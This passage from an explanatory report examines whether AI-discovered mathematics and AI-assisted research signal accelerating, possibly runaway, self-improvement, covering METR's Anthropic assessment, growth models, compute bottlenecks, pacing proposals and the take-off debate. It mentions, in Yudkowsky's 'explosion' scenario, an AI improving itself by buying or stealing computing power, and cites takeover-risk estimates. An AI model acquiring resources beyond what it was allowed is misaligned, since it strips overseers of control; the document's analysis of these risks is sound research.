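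In three of the series, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has little data from before reasoning models. The three series that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

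Epoch's estimates of the change also vary. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the turning point in April 2024, when the index went from rising about eight points a year to 15. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. There is good evidence for some acceleration in 2024, but the exact size and date of the acceleration depend on how one fits the trend lines.

The models' usefulness may grow unevenly even when an index like this rises in a straight line. As Grace pointed out in 2013, progress that is slowing down by one measure is always speeding up by another. The index also can't show a jump in a model that Epoch hasn't tested. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model, and such a model may be well ahead of any on the public chart.

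### How steady ability can produce sudden results

Steady progress in aeroplanes caused a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft became faster almost every year and their range grew gradually, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly more than about 1,600 miles. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, going about four times as fast as the quickest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean.

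Mathematical results have a similar threshold, since a proof that is 90% complete doesn't count as a solution. The formula Epoch AI uses to build its mathematics index shows how this can work. The chance that an AI model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This chance is close to zero when ability is far below the difficulty, rises steeply as ability approaches the difficulty, and reaches 50% when the two are equal.

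Suppose there are 1,000 open problems of similar difficulty, and an AI model solves about one in 400 of them in a single attempt each. Let its ability rise by the same amount every year, enough to multiply its odds of success by 7.4. The expected number of solutions would be:

- First year: 2
- Second year: 18
- Third year: 119
- Fourth year: 500
- Fifth year: 881

The AI's ability does not change suddenly in this example, but someone who follows only the news would see almost no results for two years and then many in quick succession.

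Making more attempts at each problem brings the surge of solutions sooner. If the company makes 100 independent attempts at each problem and can check them reliably, it can expect to solve about 220 problems in the first year and 840 in the second. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, spending more on attempts can produce a jump in results without any change in the model's ability.

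The explanation depends on many open problems being similarly difficult. If their difficulties were spread evenly over a wide range, steadily improving AI models would solve them at a steady rate. But there is good reason to expect some bunching, because people solve the problems within their reach and leave the others. Many of the remaining problems may be just beyond what people have managed with reasonable effort, so an AI model that reaches that level could solve many of them at about the same time.

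### Evidence for a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If the discovery had depended on a lucky idea, and each company was equally likely to have that idea on any day of a ten-year period, the chance that both would have it within three weeks of each other would be about 1%. A much better explanation is that two models of similar ability reached the same threshold.

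That argument works only if the discoveries were independent, and close timing doesn't prove that they were, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates. A company has a strong reason to spend more on a famous problem if it hears that a rival has solved it. Two models may also have learned a crucial idea from the same recent paper. The double refutation is evidence for a threshold rather than luck, but shared information could explain some of the coincidence.

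The range of problems solved in 2026 also fits the threshold explanation, because an improvement in general ability could produce results about waves, a faster matrix algorithm and a strange polyhedron. A single idea about waves might settle several related conjectures, but it would not also produce the other two results.

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from how the companies publish. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single day, but its model may have written them over a longer period. Progress would probably look smoother if results were plotted by when they were discovered rather than when they were announced.

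Spending is another possible cause. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said it had also tried other major problems without success. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes him as adding that the company hadn't spent a lot on each problem and could use much more computation. If some of those problems were solved later in the year, either a better model or a larger budget could plausibly be the reason.

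### Was there a real break in the trend?

The other possible explanation, besides a threshold, is that something made AI systems start improving much faster. This clearly happened to some extent in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Both explanations could be true, because faster progress after 2024 would have brought models to the threshold years sooner.

There is much less evidence of another break in autumn 2026. Fable 5.2's lead over the trend could be the start of faster progress, or Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model, with later progress returning to the earlier trend. A threshold combined with the 2024 acceleration can explain most of what happened without a second break.

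History gives some reason to watch for faster progress after a jump, however. Grace found that 15 of AI Impacts' trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described this as a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern also can't hold for every measure. The exponent of matrix multiplication will never fall faster after its jump, because 9/4 is the lowest possible value.

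### What data would settle it

The most informative experiment would be to give the same open problems to a series of older and newer models. OpenAI, for example, could run each earlier model on the roughly 4,000 problems behind its October release, with the same budget and no internet access, so that the models could not look up the new solutions. If the threshold explanation is right, the success rate should rise gradually over several generations, from perhaps one in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 and then one in 100. A rate that stayed near zero and then rose sharply between two consecutive models would point to a real jump.

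Older models should also be able to solve some of the problems if they get many more attempts. If a model from 2025 can solve a tenth of them with 100 times the computation, then the 2026 results are due in large part to falling costs and larger budgets. If it can't solve any, the newer model probably has an ability that the older one lacked.

Experts could also grade a random sample of failed attempts for partial progress, such as a correct strategy with one missing lemma. Many near misses from earlier models would suggest that ability had been building up before it produced full solutions. Companies could publish the date of each discovery and the number of attempts before it, so that readers could tell a surge in solutions from a surge in announcements.

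## Can AI-discovered algorithms speed up AI development itself?

Recursive self-improvement depends on a loop in which a more efficient training method lets a company build a stronger model with the same chips, and that model can then look for an even better method.

The most famous algorithms of 2026 do almost nothing directly to speed up AI development. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the proof that an exponent of 9/4 is possible has not given engineers a faster way to do it. So far, the gains have come from a series of much smaller improvements and from AI's growing share of everyday research work.

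### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google used AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them, on its own computing systems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes three results:

- **Scheduling.** Google's data centres constantly assign jobs to machines. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for judging which machine suits a job, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
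- **Model training.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models first cuts them into tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster on average.
- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve found redundant logic in the code for an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips.

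The faster kernel sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses to propose its changes. But Novikov and colleagues reported that it cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that this kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. If training efficiency doubled every year, a 1% saving would amount to about five days of progress. The gain is also one-off, so AI has to keep finding such improvements for progress to stay faster.

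### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

AI now does much of the ordinary work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

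Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Real training code has less inefficiency to remove, so a 52-fold gain on this test doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster.

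Models are weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had models suggest a next step. A second model, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

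The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up a project, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a project 50 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes only 4.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be fivefold. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

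In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and it is hard to get people to estimate such things accurately.

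### METR's estimate of the speed-up

To make its own assessment, METR had a small team work inside Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. The team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

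The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help.

The figure of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less.

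Outsiders can't check AI's share of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits from a reputation for rapid progress. However, METR took no payment for the work and had the right to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material.

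The acceleration is hard to see in published models. In November, the best of them was only about half a year ahead of Epoch AI's trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The evidence for a recent break in the trend is therefore stronger in Anthropic's internal data than in the public data, but it comes from one company's models.

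Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI development that is plausibly due to AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's figures as showing that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

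### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the size of the effect in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through larger training runs. If only the software side speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
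2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for each other. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain close to this, about twelvefold, but such self-reports are unreliable.

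Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which then causes part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of computing power.

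Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling labour would be enough if computing power for experiments also doubled. By this calculation, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, so the company could largely settle the question by publishing how much computing power its experiments used.

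### A simple model of the loop

Whether the loop merely speeds progress up or makes it run away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The standard model describes this with one equation:

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the pace.

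The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress increases with research effort. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually less than 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the pace by about 29% unless effort increases.

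If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of A also doubles R, because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

| β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
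|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 7% longer | 22 months | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | Under 2 months | 4.7 years |

When β is 0.7, AI keeps improving itself but progress slows down. When β is 0.5 or 0.3, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For β = 0.5, that time is 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, which is about 15 years. For β = 0.3, it is a little over five years. Infinitely good software is impossible, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

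If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time. The ratio λ/β therefore determines whether progress accelerates, and a fairly small change in β is enough to turn a slowdown into runaway progress.

The assumption that R rises in step with A is strong while AI still needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software, which makes each unit of AI research cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so cheap AI labour on some can't fully make up for slow human work on the rest. For example, if a model can't tell which results to trust, even a million copies of it would have to wait for a person to judge the results.

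### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past progress. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 1.4 means software doubles 1.4 times each time research effort doubles.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents estimates of these returns. Some of the best data are for computer vision, where Epoch's analysis of training efficiency gives a ratio of about 1.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher ratio for language models. With λ = 0.6, a ratio of 1.4 would produce a runaway in about nine years.

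Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use the same kind of model to weigh the feedback from AI researchers against diminishing returns. Both they and Epoch AI find it possible that the ratio is above 1, but the evidence is mixed and varies by field.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates from an AI laboratory, which its online summary gives as 1.1 for software, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing software growth by labour growth gives a ratio of about 1.3, and a ratio above 1 would mean acceleration. But computing power was also growing, and including it with a two-thirds weight lowers the ratio to about 0.95. If AI supplies more labour while computing power stays fixed, only labour's one-third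 weight counts, and the effective ratio is roughly 0.3.

The published estimates therefore range from well below 1 to well above it. Estimates that treat labour as the only input overstate what better software could achieve alone, because past researchers also had growing computing power. But the low estimate depends on an assumed weight for computing power, and it averages over a period in which the pace of progress may have changed.

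### Experiments need chips

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. The gain therefore depends on how far more thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is high for two brands of petrol, because a driver can use either, and zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

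Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite results from two models. In the first, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra AI researchers would add little without more computing power. The data on research computing and wages are too limited to settle which model is right.

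Even a moderate bottleneck greatly changes the three cases above. If labour has Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 and computing power stays fixed, the effective value of λ falls from 0.6 to 0.33. With β = 0.5, progress then slows down instead of running away in 15 years. With β = 0.3, it still runs away, but after nearly 50 years instead of five.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that Anthropic has already doubled its pace through extra AI labour without running out of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but not a later bottleneck. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, the doubling is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply.

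A better reply is that improved software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. This helps if small experiments are informative, but much less if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Past progress suggests that full-size tests often matter. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models have gained far less, at a rate closer to that of hardware improvements.

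If computing power stopped growing, companies would lose some of these gains. They could not train models at the sizes where the savings are largest, and they might overlook valuable ideas that look modest in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chips or energy could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

This is a strong objection to a runaway driven by software alone, but a weaker one to faster progress over the next few years, because companies are still buying chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies other inputs that could limit progress even if experiments did not, including data and the computing power needed to run the AI researchers themselves.

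### A proof is easier to check than a training method

AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly it can improve AI. Lean can check a proof, but somebody has to train and test a model to find out whether a new training method produces a better one.

If each test uses 100 chips for a day, testing 300 training ideas takes 30,000 chip-days, whereas one computer might check 300 proofs in a few hours. A more capable model can save much of this computing time by proposing better ideas or stopping bad experiments early, but it can't avoid testing altogether.

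In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude agents could find better ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, over a combined 800 hours and for about $18,000. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

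AI should therefore improve fastest in the parts of its own development that have quick, reliable tests. AlphaEvolve's kernel and Anthropic's training-code exercise are both examples, because a computer can time a program in moments and check that its output is still correct.

A galactic algorithm could help only indirectly, if someone turned the idea behind it into a practical method. The 2026 proofs are more immediately relevant to AI development because general reasoning models produced many of them, and models of the same kind write code and plan experiments. The proofs are evidence that these models are becoming better researchers, even when the theorems don't help build AI.

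### A wait between one model and the next

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

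The proposal assumes that new models speed up AI research. If they contributed little, keeping them out of it for two months would make little difference. In the growth model, a fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If each doubling of software required one new model, a 60-day wait would make a 12-month doubling about a sixth longer and a doubling of under two months more than twice as long.

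In practice the delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the rule using a take-off model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on the take-off model, but waiting generally has a small effect because the previous AI model is usually only slightly worse.

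Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the company has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Critics consider this far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement begins, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls for a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable,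 partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Any such rule also has to define what counts as helping to build the next model. Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". During the wait, an engineer might use a new model to schedule jobs more efficiently in the company's data centres, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. This would free computing power for the researchers building the next model, even though the work isn't aimed at improving that model's capabilities.

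## What do rival views of take-off speed predict about breakthroughs?

People were arguing about whether AI's work on AI would lead to runaway progress long before anyone could measure that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects one system to become far more capable than everything else with little warning. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of take-off speed, expect weaker systems to change the world first. None of the three wrote mainly about mathematics or cryptanalysis, but their views imply different patterns of breakthroughs in both fields.

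### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about the return on an investment, namely how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

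He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Chicago the figure was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the physicists shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the figure had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase of less than 1% in the figure would therefore have made the reaction too fast for people to watch and stop.

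Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium. He uses the reactor to introduce three possible outcomes:

- In a **fizzle**, extra effort brings in less and less. Suppose the return is the natural logarithm of the effort. A million units of effort then return about 14, and reinvesting those 14 raises the next return by about one part in a million.
- In a **combustion**, AI adds to growth much as people do now. The economy speeds up, but no single system matters much.
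- In an **explosion**, an AI improves itself quickly with what it already has, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing computing power. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion partly by pointing to human evolution. As far as anyone can tell, it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become drastically harder to produce. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could.

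The evolutionary argument is weak on its own, since the things that are hard to evolve may differ from those that are hard to engineer. The reinvestment argument is better because it identifies something that would be new, although it doesn't establish how large the returns would be.

### Hanson and Christiano: a worse version comes first

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated take-off speed on a blog in late 2008, under the name "foom". Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights could produce large gains, so a system might go from unimpressive to dominant with few steps in between. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across the economy, and that one project is unlikely to outpace everyone else combined.

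Yudkowsky's 2013 paper attributes the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Growth in that scenario would still be fast, since Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, so when the more powerful AI arrived, the world would be changing almost as fast as that AI could change it.

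When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued again in 2021, Christiano asked why a self-contained group of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky compared this to asking what effect *Homo erectus* had on global warming. A species can become much more capable over a long time without affecting the particular measure that later rises sharply.

Christiano's argument for smooth progress applies only to crowded fields, where many people are already investing heavily and will have taken the easy gains. In a neglected field, one newcomer might leap ahead. This condition is reasonable, but people can disagree about whether a field is crowded. Few people were working seriously on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers began, but flight was a fairly crowded field if one counts balloons and airships.

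### What each view implies for theorems and ciphers

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly difficult to identify events that they disagreed about and that would happen soon enough to test their views. Yudkowsky named three developments he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect the training run until after the main danger had passed.

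The predictions in this table are therefore derived from the two views. Neither side wrote them down.

| | If a few insights unlock a great deal | If a worse version comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before a famous result | Failures with little to show for them | Near misses and partial results |
| Rival companies | One far ahead | Several at about the same level |
| Source of the results | One master idea | Many separate ideas |
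| Before serious harm | Little or no warning | Smaller incidents and weaker attacks |

Mathematics had plenty of near misses. AI systems made small improvements to known answers in 2025 and settled famous but narrower conjectures in the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on August 10, reported a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis that still raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line. The full proof came 102 days later.

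Scientific American noted at the time that this partial result did not bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis any nearer, but Christiano's argument is about what AI systems can do. A slightly worse version of a system that can prove the hypothesis would try, fail and prove something easier, and such a system existed in August.

Cryptanalysis looks similar. Before models could break many of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench, an older model often identified the right weakness but couldn't write a working attack.

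Two companies reached gold-medal level at the same olympiad in 2025, and two announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day in 2026. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) records ten mathematical results from OpenAI a few days after Anthropic's attacks on ciphers and signatures. In these cases, no laboratory looks far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky could reply that his prediction is about what happens once an AI can improve itself, and that companies may well be level until then. This is a fair reply, but it becomes weaker as AI does more of the research. If METR is right that AI has already contributed to a doubling in Anthropic's pace, then self-improvement has partly started, and Anthropic has not yet left its rivals far behind.

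**One idea or many.** The best evidence that a single idea can speed up AI progress in many fields is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, after which benchmark scores rose two to three times as fast as before. One change in training method improved programming, mathematics and cryptanalysis together. But its inventors had no lasting monopoly, because other companies had their own reasoning models within months.

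The results rest on many separate ideas, and the models that produced them did not immediately dominate mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying after the August announcement, "We still haven't solved math." Brown meant that the company's model, Astra, was not building new branches of mathematics.

**Warning before harm.** HAWK was broken while it was still a candidate, and the published attacks on AES and other ciphers apply only to weakened versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged weaknesses in deployed systems, but there is no public report that anyone has exploited them. So far, warnings have come first. This is weaker evidence about take-off speed than the other three comparisons, because the warnings came from companies that chose to disclose what they found. A criminal or an intelligence agency with the same model would have had good reason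 to keep the weaknesses secret.

Overall, the record up to December 2026 fits Hanson and Christiano better. It doesn't come close to refuting Yudkowsky, because he expects progress to look much like business as usual until the final stage. That makes his view hard to test in advance, and it also means that ordinary progress in proving theorems doesn't support it.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree on one nearby question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), an AI that existed before the contest had to reach the gold standard within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an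 AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

The stake was reputation. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. A neutral observer who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by only about 10%, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later agreed that observers needn't change their trust by the full amount, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

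On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano confirmed there that he would judge by the 2025 contest. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models then scored exactly the minimum for gold. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given an AI a 4% chance of solving.

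Neither man appears to have published a later account of what the result showed, but Christiano said in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (very fast) take-off from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that such an early success would suggest take-off depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slowly building ever larger models.

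Christiano's move from 30% to 50% implies that he thought a gold medal about 2.3 times as likely if a hard take-off was coming than if it wasn't. Given his overall 8% for the medal, that means about 13% if it was and 6% if it wasn't. He thought the medal unlikely either way, but it was informative because it was about half as likely on his own view.

He also described the bet's limits. AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and had received little funding, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

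The way the medal arrived supports this caution. Google DeepMind's specialised systems had missed gold by a single point in 2024. Epoch AI pointed out that AlphaProof had already solved a harder problem in 2024 than any of the five that the new models solved in 2025. The sixth problem of 2025 was much harder still. A worse version did come first, by a year, though it came sooner than Christiano expected. (He had put only about 20% on a bronze or silver.)

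Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit for the date, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. The progress that led to it looked more like what Christiano had described than what Yudkowsky had.

### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, now expects events to move very quickly. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He also said he thinks AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

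Christiano's view still differs from Yudkowsky's theory. He worries most about the growing automation of AI research, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. In that process, many contributions build up, and no single decisive insight is needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

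Still, Christiano's forecast gives substantial weight to a future that his old economic test could well classify as fast, even though he is best known for arguing that take-off will be slow. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. He also told Patel there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

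The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI will soon drive its own improvement. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation in which Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimate the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both think either probability is high enough to demand a serious plan.

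### Does a sudden theorem support fast take-off?

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture felt like a jump to mathematicians at the time. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, describes how Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning to find that others had already verified it. By lunchtime, his colleagues at Imperial College were talking about nothing else.

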